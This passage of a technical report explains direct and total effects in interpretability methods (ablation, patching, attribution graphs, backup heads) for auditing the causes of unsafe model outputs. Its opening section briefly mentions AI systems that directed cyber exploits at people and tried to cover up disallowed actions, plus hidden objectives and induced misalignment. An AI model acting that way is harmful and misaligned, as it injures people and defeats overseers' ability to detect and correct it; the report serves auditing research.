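# Direct and total effects in blaming parts of an AI model for unsafe behaviour

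## What does it mean to blame part of a model?

Direct and total effects are two measures of how much one part of a system contributes to an outcome. In an AI model, a part's direct effect is what it contributes straight to the output while everything else stays the same. Its total effect is the change in the output when someone alters the part and lets everything after it react. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the terms to a 1992 paper by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland and to later work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The two measures often identify different parts as important, which makes it hard to decide what inside a model produced an unsafe output.

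That person is usually an auditor, someone who investigates how a model behaves and why. Developers run some audits before they release a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. Other audits start after something has gone wrong. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a growing need at Anthropic for forensic investigation and root-cause analysis, following incidents in which AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or attempted to cover up disallowed actions.

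Finding the cause of unsafe behaviour matters because the remedy depends on it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses requests unevenly across groups of people. The pattern might be common to language models, specific to one model family, or the product of a hidden objective in this model alone. Each cause calls for a different fix, but the model's outputs alone may not distinguish them.

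In OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a model that had been given extra training on inaccurate health information and then began to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. For some prompts, the model gave an acceptable answer on one run and a misaligned one on another. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 such pairs of answers and looked for what inside the model caused the difference.

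### From text to logits

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and produces a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (3,584 or 4,096 in the mid-sized models that Wu and Che examined). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

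An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result at the current position. If the text mentions a bomb in its third word and asks for instructions in its twentieth, the third word can influence the processing of the twentieth only through attention heads. The MLP applies the same calculation at every position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, passes each neuron through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original size. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), each MLP neuron amounts to one fixed vector, which the model adds in proportion to how active the neuron is. *Understanding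 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention moves and combines information, while MLPs transform features and do much of the recall of facts.

Neither block overwrites what came before. Each one adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the stream after layer *l* is

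z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the output of the attention block and m(l) the output of the MLP. After the last layer the stream therefore equals the vector of the original token plus everything that any component has added. (A component, from here on, is any part of the model whose output an auditor can read and replace: a head, a whole layer of heads, an MLP, a neuron.) The model rescales this final sum and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities.

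Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the two likely first tokens of the reply are "Sure", with a logit of 4, and "Sorry", with a logit of 2. The margin in favour of complying is 2, which makes "Sure" about 7.4 times as probable as "Sorry" (e² ≈ 7.4). Because the final stream is a sum, the auditor can split this margin into contributions from each part of the model. One head may have added 3 to the margin, for example, while an MLP subtracted 1. McGrath and colleagues show that this split is exact as long as the rescaling factor keeps its original value.

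The direct effect is only part of the head's effect on the margin. Each component calculates its output from the stream as earlier components have left it, so the head that added the 3 points also changed the input of every component after it. Some of those may have added or subtracted points of their own in response. Direct and total effects can differ because a component's output is both a term in the final sum and part of the input to later components.

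The example is simplified because it looks at a single token. A real answer has hundreds, and the model produces them one at a time, adding each one to the input for the next. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing a model's computation explain one token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. An auditor with a long harmful answer must usually choose one point to represent the whole answer, such as the point where the model complies instead of refusing.

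### Features and steering

Heads and neurons are convenient parts to blame because the architecture already defines them, but they are not always intelligible. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so learning that it was active during an unsafe answer may reveal very little. According to a popular hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A direction that tends to stand for a single concept is called a feature.

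The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers train this separate network on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from the list. In the standard version, training minimises

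‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one, zᵢ the entries of the long list, and λ the price of using them. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards getting by with few entries. Every entry has its own direction, and researchers work out a label for it from the texts that activate it most strongly or from the tokens whose logits it raises. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an autoencoder with two million entries. In the misaligned model, the features they ranked highest matched tokens such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

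Such labels are persuasive, perhaps too persuasive. The training objective doesn't take into account what the model does with a direction, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour. They add that a model may represent refusal in other places besides a direction that controls it. Shone and Dunlap have returned to plain neurons, and find that these steer a model's behaviour about as well as directions found through training.

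Steering a model means adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction in its activations and seeing how the behaviour changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtracted features from the misaligned model and added them to a well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the answers. The strongest feature, named "provocative", raised misalignment by 53%. It was also the strongest in a second study, on a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, and raised that behaviour by 40%.

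This is good evidence that the feature can produce bad behaviour, but weaker evidence that it did so in any given answer, because steering supplies an activation that the original run may have lacked. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that some search methods favour features that could most strongly cause a given answer, whereas theirs also takes into account whether the feature was active at the time. An auditor assigning blame needs the second kind of method. Steering can even mislead an auditor about whether a feature promotes or suppresses a behaviour. Anthropic reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that strongly amplifying a feature associated with a forbidden action often suppressed the action.

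### Taking a component out

The more natural test of what a component did is to remove it and run the rest of the model. Researchers call this ablation. The later layers still need a vector in place of the component's output, and there are three common choices. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a collection of texts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other input, often a close variant of the original.

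The choice can change the verdict. For example, the head that contributed 3 points to the margin of 2 in favour of "Sure" might contribute 2 points on an average prompt and half a point on a harmless variant of the request. For now, this example ignores any reaction by later components.

| Ablation | What the head contributes afterwards | New margin for "Sure" | Likelier first token |
|---|---|---|---|
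| None | 3 | 2 | "Sure" |
| Zero | 0 | −1 | "Sorry" |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | "Sure" |
| Resample | 0.5 | −0.5 | "Sorry" |

An auditor who used mean ablation would conclude that the model complies with or without this head. The other two methods would make the head look decisive.

Zero ablation is simple but has little else to recommend it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for the main experiments but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to think it is neutral for a model, so the study repeats them with mean ablation. A neuron's typical activation may be far from zero, in which case zeroing it gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation for this reason, and adds that these methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen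 texts, leaving in place whatever is constant.

That selectivity is useful when the auditor has chosen the comparison well. Mueller and colleagues give an example from grammar, where replacing activations from "The key" with activations from "The keys" exposes the components that are sensitive to singular and plural, and hardly anything else. But the same selectivity can cause the auditor to miss a component that contributes to unsafe behaviour. If a component pushes towards compliance on every request, harmful or harmless, then swapping in its output from a harmless request changes nothing. Resampling is also noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and still saw substantial variation between replacements. A component's total effect is therefore always relative to some replacement, and a report that omits the replacement is incomplete.

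Cost is the other practical limit. Each ablation needs its own run of the model, and two million features would need two million runs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore estimated the result of mean ablation from the slope of the model's loss, a number that grows as the answer in question becomes less probable. For a feature with direction d, the estimate is

−(g · d)((a − ā) · d),

where a is the activation on this prompt, ā the average activation, and g the slope of the loss at a. A feature scores highly if it was more active than usual and if its activity made the answer more likely. They took the difference between the scores for the misaligned and the acceptable answer to each prompt, which cancels much of what the two answers have in common. The shortcut assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between a and ā, and it fails where the slope changes sharply.

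### The network as a causal graph

Blaming part of a model treats the model as a system of causes and effects, and a neural network fits this description unusually well. McGrath and colleagues describe it as a structural causal model. The prompt is the outside condition, every activation is a variable that a known function calculates from earlier variables, and the logits are the outcome. Intervening means cutting one variable off from its usual inputs, setting it to a chosen value and recalculating everything downstream. Ablation is one such intervention. The logits for a given prompt are the same every time. Randomness enters only when the software draws the next token from the probabilities.

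An auditor can run the same prompt twice, once with a head intact and once with a substitute in its place, and keep everything else exactly the same. Medical researchers cannot do this, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it at the same moment and in the same state of health. They compare groups instead, and worry about how the groups differ. Accident investigators have only one crash and cannot run it again. McGrath and colleagues observe that studying a model is almost the reverse of most real-world causal analysis, because the investigator knows the causal model with certainty, can read every variable at once, and can carry out long chains of interventions quickly.

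Doctors understand blood pressure, but most of the variables an auditor finds in a network stand for nothing obvious. Even the right size of unit to examine is uncertain, and Mueller and colleagues describe the trade-off. Whole layers are few and quick to test, but each has many functions. Neurons are finer, but n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups, too many to search. Directions can be easier to interpret than either, but there are infinitely many, and finding the useful ones requires extra methods that introduce their own errors. McGrath and colleagues chose whole layers and acknowledged that these are probably too coarse.

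Two auditors with the same model, prompt and replacement value can each calculate their preferred measure exactly. If one blames an early attention layer and the other blames a different part, more data will not resolve the disagreement, because they measured different things. In medicine, by contrast, two researchers who disagree about a cause may only need more patients.

### Blame without duties

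To blame someone ordinarily means to hold that they did something and that they should not have done it. Only the first part can apply to an attention head, because a head has no duties, could not have known better, and cannot learn from punishment. Evidence about a head's causal role may bear on whether a developer was careless or a company owes compensation, but it cannot settle those questions, which are about people and organisations.

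Blaming a component means picking it out as the cause to act on, perhaps by deleting it, retraining it, or watching its activity for early signs of trouble. A fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but investigators name the spark because nobody can run a warehouse without oxygen. Likewise, a model needs its token vectors to produce an unsafe answer, but it needs them for every other answer too. An auditor therefore wants a component that accounts for this particular behaviour and that someone can act on. Barez and colleagues caution that even a correctly identified mechanism may not give reliable control over the behaviour.

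McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer would often increase its own contribution, making up for much of the loss. Suppose the same happens with an unsafe answer. In the intact model, an early layer contributes strongly to the answer and a later one contributes little. When the early layer is ablated, the later one makes up for much of its contribution, so the answer hardly changes. McGrath and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether the responsible component is the one that has the effect in the intact model or the ones that compensate once it is gone, and they left the question open.

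## How are direct and total effects measured?

The auditor measures both effects by comparing the margin before and after an ablation. For the total effect, the later components run on their changed inputs, while for the direct effect the auditor resets them to their original outputs.

Pearl's do-operator makes this exact. The expression do(Z = z′) stands for an intervention that sets the variable Z to the value z′. McGrath and colleagues write Y(u | do(Z = z′)) for the outcome Y on the prompt u after such an intervention, and Y(u) for the outcome without one. Their definitions are

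total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u),

where M stands for all the other variables in the network and m(u) for the values they had in the original run. The two formulas differ only in the term M = m(u). A third quantity, the indirect effect, leaves the component at its normal value z and gives all the others the values m̃ that they take after the ablation:

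indirect effect = Y(u | do(Z = z, M = m̃)) − Y(u).

A negative effect means the change lowered the outcome. If ablating a head has a direct effect of −3 on the margin for an unsafe answer, the head was directly adding 3 points to that margin.

### Reading a direct effect off the logits

In most systems, measuring a direct effect would take a special run with everything else pinned in place. Transformers allow a shortcut, because the final residual stream is a sum. The model divides this sum by a scale factor σ (the root mean square of its entries, in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied) and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector of weights for each token. Let w be the vector for "Sure" minus the vector for "Sorry", with the model's fixed rescaling weights folded in. The margin is then

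(e · w + Σ a(l) · w + Σ m(l) · w) / σ,

where e is the vector of the original token, and a(l) and m(l) are the attention and MLP outputs of layer *l*. Suppose the auditor replaces one attention output a(l) with ã and holds σ and everything else fixed. All the other terms cancel, and the direct effect is

(ã − a(l)) · w / σ.

With zero ablation, a component's direct effect is its own term with the sign reversed, so the auditor can calculate it for every component from a single ordinary run. Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

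Holding σ fixed is an assumption, because the scale depends on the whole stream and an actual ablation changes it. If removing one output shrank σ by 10%, every remaining contribution would grow by about 11%, even if no other component changed its output.

The method also misses components that act only through other components. An MLP neuron at the word "bomb" in the middle of a prompt has, by definition, no direct effect on the reply, because its output can reach the final position only through an attention head. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues point out in *AtP* (2024) that direct effects take little compute to calculate but cannot locate such components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that direct logit attribution degrades with distance from the unembedding matrix, and argues that this is why all the compensating components found so far are in late layers.

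### A model with four parts

In this example, a model with four parts (U, A, B and C) runs on a prompt about a dangerous topic. U detects the topic but adds nothing directly to the margin for the unsafe answer. If U is on, A adds 3 to that margin. B adds 2, but only if U is on and A is off. C subtracts a third of A's output. In the intact model, the margin is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, so the model complies. Ablating a part means setting its output to zero. The example does not use the scale σ.

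To measure the direct effect of ablating A, the auditor holds B at 0 and C at −1, so the margin drops from 2 to −1, a change of −3. To measure the total effect, the auditor lets B and C respond to the ablation. B switches on and adds 2, while C contributes 0 because it has nothing left to subtract from. The margin stays at 2, so the total effect is 0.

| Part ablated | Direct effect | Margin once the rest has reacted | Total effect |
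|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| A and B together | −3 | 0 | −2 |

Three auditors can all calculate correctly and still blame different parts. One who ranks single parts by direct effect will blame A, which produced the unsafe answer in this run. One who ranks them by total effect will blame U, without which neither A nor B would have done anything. One who tests pairs will find that A and B together can sustain the answer, and that removing either one alone does not prevent it. How to divide the blame between A and B is a separate problem.

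The indirect effect of ablating A is +3, which exactly offsets the direct effect. Two points come from B, a backup component that contributes nothing in the intact model and becomes active when A is ablated. The third comes from C, a counterweight that counteracts A in the intact model and stops when A is ablated. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures repair as the gap between the output after an ablation and the output if no other component had changed in response. Here that gap is 2 − (−1) = 3.

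A total effect of zero is therefore hard to interpret by itself. McGrath and colleagues describe two toy systems where a component x has no total effect on the output. In one, a later part always subtracts exactly what x adds, so x never changes the output. In the other, a later part does nothing while x is intact and supplies the missing amount when x is removed. An unimportant component would also have a total effect of zero. The direct effect distinguishes both systems from one where the component writes nothing, but telling the two systems apart requires examining the later parts.

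B is even harder to find, because its direct and total effects are both zero in the intact model. But once A is off, ablating B lowers the margin by 2. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this pattern as a search method. It first removes the main circuit, then looks for previously weak components that have become important. It concludes that a component's causal importance depends on what else remains available.

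### Two meanings of "indirect"

Researchers use the same words for different quantities. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In one example, given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They called this proportional increase, about 92.6, the total effect.

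They then chose a component, such as a neuron, and split the effect in two. For the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it takes when the prompt has "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. (Epidemiologists call these natural effects.)

Vig and colleagues treat a word in the prompt as the cause and the neuron as an intermediate step between that word and the answer. For McGrath and colleagues, the cause is the component itself. The "indirect effect" that Vig and colleagues measured therefore comes from the same intervention as the "total effect" of McGrath and colleagues, which replaces one activation and lets everything after it react. The "direct effect" of Vig and colleagues covers every route from the word to the answer that avoids the neuron, so it excludes what the neuron writes straight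 to the logits.

| Intervention | Vig and colleagues | McGrath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the component's output, let later components react | Indirect effect of the input | Total effect of the component |
| Replace the component's output, hold all others fixed | No separate name | Direct effect of the component |
| Change the input, hold the component fixed | Direct effect of the input | No separate name |

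Both vocabularies are still in use. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the difference that intervening on a component makes, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of steering a model's refusals, uses the term the same way. An auditor who reads that a head has a large "indirect effect" on refusal therefore cannot conclude that the head works through other heads. From here on, this report uses the terms as McGrath and colleagues defined them.

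The four-part model also shows that the two effects of an input need not add up to its total effect. Suppose the auditor swaps the dangerous topic for a harmless one. U switches off and the margin falls by 2. To measure the effect through A, the auditor keeps the dangerous topic and sets A to 0, its value on the harmless prompt. B compensates, so the margin does not change. To measure the effect through every other route, the auditor uses the harmless topic and holds A at 3, which again leaves the margin at 2. The input therefore has a total effect of −2, but none of it seems to pass through A or any other route. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects did roughly add up for gender bias, which they called surprising because the model they studied is so nonlinear.

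### Activation patching

The methods that auditors use in practice differ mainly in which later components they allow to react. Suppose that B is an attention head and C is an MLP. The common methods would then report the following changes for ablating A:

| Method | What reacts after the change to A | Reported change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Nothing | −3 |
| Path patching to the logits | MLPs, but no other heads | −2 |
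| Attribution patching | Everything, as far as its slope predicts | −2 |
| Attribution graph | Active features, with attention frozen | −2 |
| Activation patching | Everything | 0 |

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen pair of prompts, one on which the behaviour occurs and a reference prompt on which it does not. In one of the pairs that Kramár and colleagues used, the first prompt gave the city as Barcelona and asked for the country, and the second did the same for Beijing. The measured effect is

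I(n) = L(M(x | do(n ← n(x′)))) − L(M(x)),

where n is the component, M the model, x and x′ the two prompts, and L the measured outcome. This is the total effect.

The auditor can also patch in the other direction, starting from the reference prompt and inserting an activation from the prompt with the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues explain that this roughly tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour, whereas the first version tests whether it is necessary. The difference matters a great deal when a component has a backup, because the first version can miss that component's effect. In the four-part model, taking A out of the dangerous run changes nothing, but putting A's output of 3 into the harmless run, where U is off and B cannot switch on, raises the margin from 0 to 2.

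Such interactions may be rarer than the example suggests. Vig and colleagues compared the effect of intervening on all attention heads at once with the sum of the effects of intervening on each head separately. The two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, so the heads they studied mostly worked independently. In the four-part model, by contrast, the separate effects of A and B sum to 0, but their joint effect is −2.

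Researchers often average a component's effect across many prompts, which can also hide a component that caused the unsafe behaviour. Kramár and colleagues note that a component with a large effect on only one prompt then gets a low score. A low score may be right for someone who wants to know how a model usually works, but an auditor investigating a single incident may care only about the prompt involved in it.

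### Path patching

Activation patching changes everything that depends on a component. To find out which connections carry the effect, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching. They studied how GPT-2 small, a version with 12 layers, works out who receives something in a sentence. If Mary and John go to a store and John hands over a drink, for example, the next word should be "Mary". The model preferred the correct name by an average margin of 3.56. For each sentence they made a second version with three unrelated names, then proceeded in steps:

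1. Run the model on both versions and store all the activations.
2. Run the original again, with one head's output taken from the second version and every other head frozen at its original output. Record what arrives at a chosen receiver, such as a later head or the end of the residual stream.
3. Run the original once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it react.

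When the receiver was the end of the stream, this procedure found three late heads whose replacement sharply lowered the margin. These heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. Two other late heads push the output away from the correct name, so replacing them raised the margin.

Wang and colleagues called this a direct effect, but they froze only the attention heads, so MLPs and normalization could still react. Their direct effect covers every route that avoids other heads, which makes it broader than the one in direct logit attribution. In the four-part model, C is an MLP, so it stops subtracting when A is removed, while B stays frozen. The result is −2 instead of −3.

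Testing connections one by one can also mislead, because each of U's connections can seem unimportant even though U matters. If the auditor patches only the connection from U to A, then A switches off, B takes over and the margin stays at 2. Patching only the connection from U to B also leaves the margin at 2, since B was already off. Patching both lowers the margin by 2.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream, has four paths:

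y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Feeding a different prompt into x₃ alone changes only the path that runs through both layers. This lets an auditor state that certain paths matter, replace the input to all the others, and see how much of the behaviour remains.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this test to a well-known explanation of how models repeat earlier text, for example by completing "N" as "Nathan" if that name has already appeared. In a small model with two attention layers, the paths in the standard explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the effect of the heads involved. Adding more paths through which those heads could read the same tokens raised this to 48.6%. An explanation can therefore identify the main parts correctly and still miss about half of their effect. These percentages are averages, and the researchers suggest looking at the worst case instead when rare failures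 matter.

Path patching can also show what a backup head responds to. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found that selected backup heads contributed more after the heads they backed up were fully ablated. They hardly changed when only the direct input from those heads was removed. The backups seem to respond to changes in the wider computation, so removing only that direct input would not have revealed their role.

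### Attribution patching

Patching every component is expensive. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Attribution patching is the slope-based shortcut that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used to rank features, with a second prompt in place of the average. It needs only two forward runs and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes for all components at once. The estimate is

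Î(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n,

the change in the activation multiplied by the slope of the outcome at the original activation.

Because the slope includes every downstream route, this estimates the total effect, but it captures only how later components respond to a tiny change. In the four-part model, a small increase in A adds 1 to the margin per unit, and C's response subtracts 1/3. B does not change, because A is still on. The slope is therefore 2/3, and the estimate for removing all 3 units is −2. This matches neither the true direct effect, which is −3, nor the true total effect, which is 0.

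Kramár and colleagues identified two common ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One occurs in attention, when a head already puts nearly all its weight on one word. A small change then hardly affects that weight, although a large change might redirect it completely. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the model.

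The other problem arises when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of −10 and an indirect effect of +9.5, for a total of −0.5. If the slope overstates the indirect effect by just 5%, the estimated total becomes −0.025, a twentieth of the true value, and the neuron drops far down the list. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the slope through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. In the four-part model, blocking C changes the estimate for A from −2 to −3. Their improved method, AtP*, combines the two fixes.

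They tested the cancellation theory by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. Among the neurons that the second fix rescued, they report ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. A third had no direct effect, so cancellation cannot be the whole explanation. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. Cancellation also depended on the pair of prompts, and the fix helped less when they averaged over many pairs. An auditor explaining a single bad answer therefore has more reason to worry about cancellation than a researcher studying a general ability.

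Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts, which helps when the slope at the original point is near zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and *Beyond Patching* (2026) both describe this method. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead uses a small number of real patches to learn where the estimates go wrong. It cautions that even when the estimates for single components are accurate, intervening on a group of them together may not have the expected effect.

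Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter. The auditor ranks all components by their estimates, then runs activation patching on the top candidates. This exposes false alarms, as judged by total effect. In the four-part model, A would make the shortlist because its estimate is −2, then be rejected because its activation patching score is 0. They acknowledge that activation patching can understate a component's importance when later components compensate. They also question whether anyone needs another fast way to find components with high direct effects, since direct logit attribution already provides one.

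### Attribution graphs

The methods so far give each component a score. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, for mapping how features influence one another on one prompt. The researchers first train a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reproduces what the MLPs do instead of rebuilding a single activation. The transcoder then replaces the MLPs with features that are easier to interpret. In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly.

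They then freeze the attention patterns and the normalization at their original values. This removes every nonlinear step between one feature and the next, so the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active s was and w(s→t) is the combined strength of all the linear routes between them. For a prompt that asked for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the graph contained paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials, and from these to the output "DAG".

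Each edge is a direct effect only in the sense that it does not pass through other features in the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that an edge may still pass through attention heads, as long as their patterns stay frozen. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs of the differences between two models, in which edges also pass through the original model's MLPs. The same influence can therefore be direct in one graph and indirect in another, depending on what the researcher chose as nodes.

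To measure influence over several steps, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If W is the resulting table of weights, the total influence along paths of every length is

W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. In the four-part model, A supplies three quarters of the input to the margin and C one quarter. C's input comes entirely from A, and A's comes entirely from U. U and A therefore both score 1, and C scores 0.25. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated real features, these influence scores predicted the effect on the output significantly better than the direct edges did. The scores for one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

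Frozen attention is a serious limitation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph can show that the model wrote "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that name. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces the signals that make a head attend where it does, using only one run and no replacement model.

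Error nodes can prevent tracing in the cases that interest a safety auditor. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Backup components pose a different problem, because the graph includes only features that were active in the original run, and B was inactive. If B is an attention head, the frozen patterns stop it from reacting, and if it were an MLP feature, it would not appear in the graph. Either way, the graph would predict that removing A lowers the margin by 2. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from becoming active, which means going back to removing components and observing how the rest of the model responds.

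## How often do the two measures disagree?

Researchers first came across the disagreement by accident. In 2022 Wang and colleagues used path patching to find three heads in GPT-2 small, which they called name movers, that copy the recipient's name to the output ("Mary", when John hands her a drink). To check whether they had missed any name movers, they ablated all three at once and looked at what was left.

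### The backup name movers

The name movers were the obvious cause of the correct answer when judged by direct effect. When Wang and colleagues simulated each of them attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They ablated the three heads by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about who should receive the drink. The margin for the correct name fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, although the heads' direct effect implied a much larger drop.

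Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, and acknowledged that their cut-off for inclusion was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the other name, "John". The two heads that normally push against the correct name now did so less, and one of them began to push towards it.

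*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the experiment in 2026 and confirmed the main finding. On its prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, a fall of 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was keeping the margin up, the researchers removed the name movers again and froze the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This departure from simple addition is far larger than the one Vig and colleagues found for gender bias.

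The starting value of 0.57 shows that the backups, taken together, were already contributing in the intact model. It is now disputed whether backups stay idle until other heads fail, as their name suggests. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* finds that seven of the ten heads it could test in this circuit are counterweights, already active before any ablation. Under either account of the mechanism, the three heads with the largest direct effects in favour of the right name have a small total effect as a group.

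### The Hydra effect

A finding from a single circuit in a small model might not hold in other models. Wang and colleagues themselves suspected that theirs was a side effect of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. A year later, McGrath and colleagues tested a much larger model. They had been trying to automate ablation studies and noticed that the model's computation kept changing as they removed more of it.

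The researchers tested Chinchilla 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, on 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. For every prompt, they calculated the direct and total effects of each layer's attention block and MLP at the last token of the prompt. They measured these effects on the logit of the model's most likely next token, relative to the average logit of the vocabulary.

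For most prompts and layers, they found that the direct effect was larger than the total effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes what it writes to the output and should also disrupt any later layer that relies on it. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, so in earlier layers the direct effect was a poor predictor of what removing the layer would do.

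To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In their first examples, the contribution of a single attention layer two or more layers downstream rose sharply, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Several late MLPs had been lowering the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was ablated. In the terms used here, these MLPs were counterweights. Attention supplied more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early, and by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs.

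McGrath and colleagues added up these reactions for each ablation and compared the sum with the direct effect of the removed layer. At layer 23, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, so the reaction was highly predictable. The share of the loss that the later layers restored is a separate measure, given by the slope of the relationship, and it was about 70% at the middle layers. An ablation there with a direct effect of −3 would have a total effect of about −0.9. The slope was below 1 at every layer past the thirteenth, so the repair at those layers was incomplete on average.

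The study showed that dropout cannot be what makes models compensate in general, because Chinchilla was trained without it. The 70% figure has proved less reliable as a general estimate. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed comparable amounts of direct contribution from six models on the task of naming the right person. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up slightly more than the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, made up only about a quarter.

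The study was also coarse, because it removed whole attention layers. Each layer contains many heads, and removing them all might cause reactions that a smaller change would not. The study used only one kind of prompt, short statements with a single factual answer.

### Single heads on ordinary text

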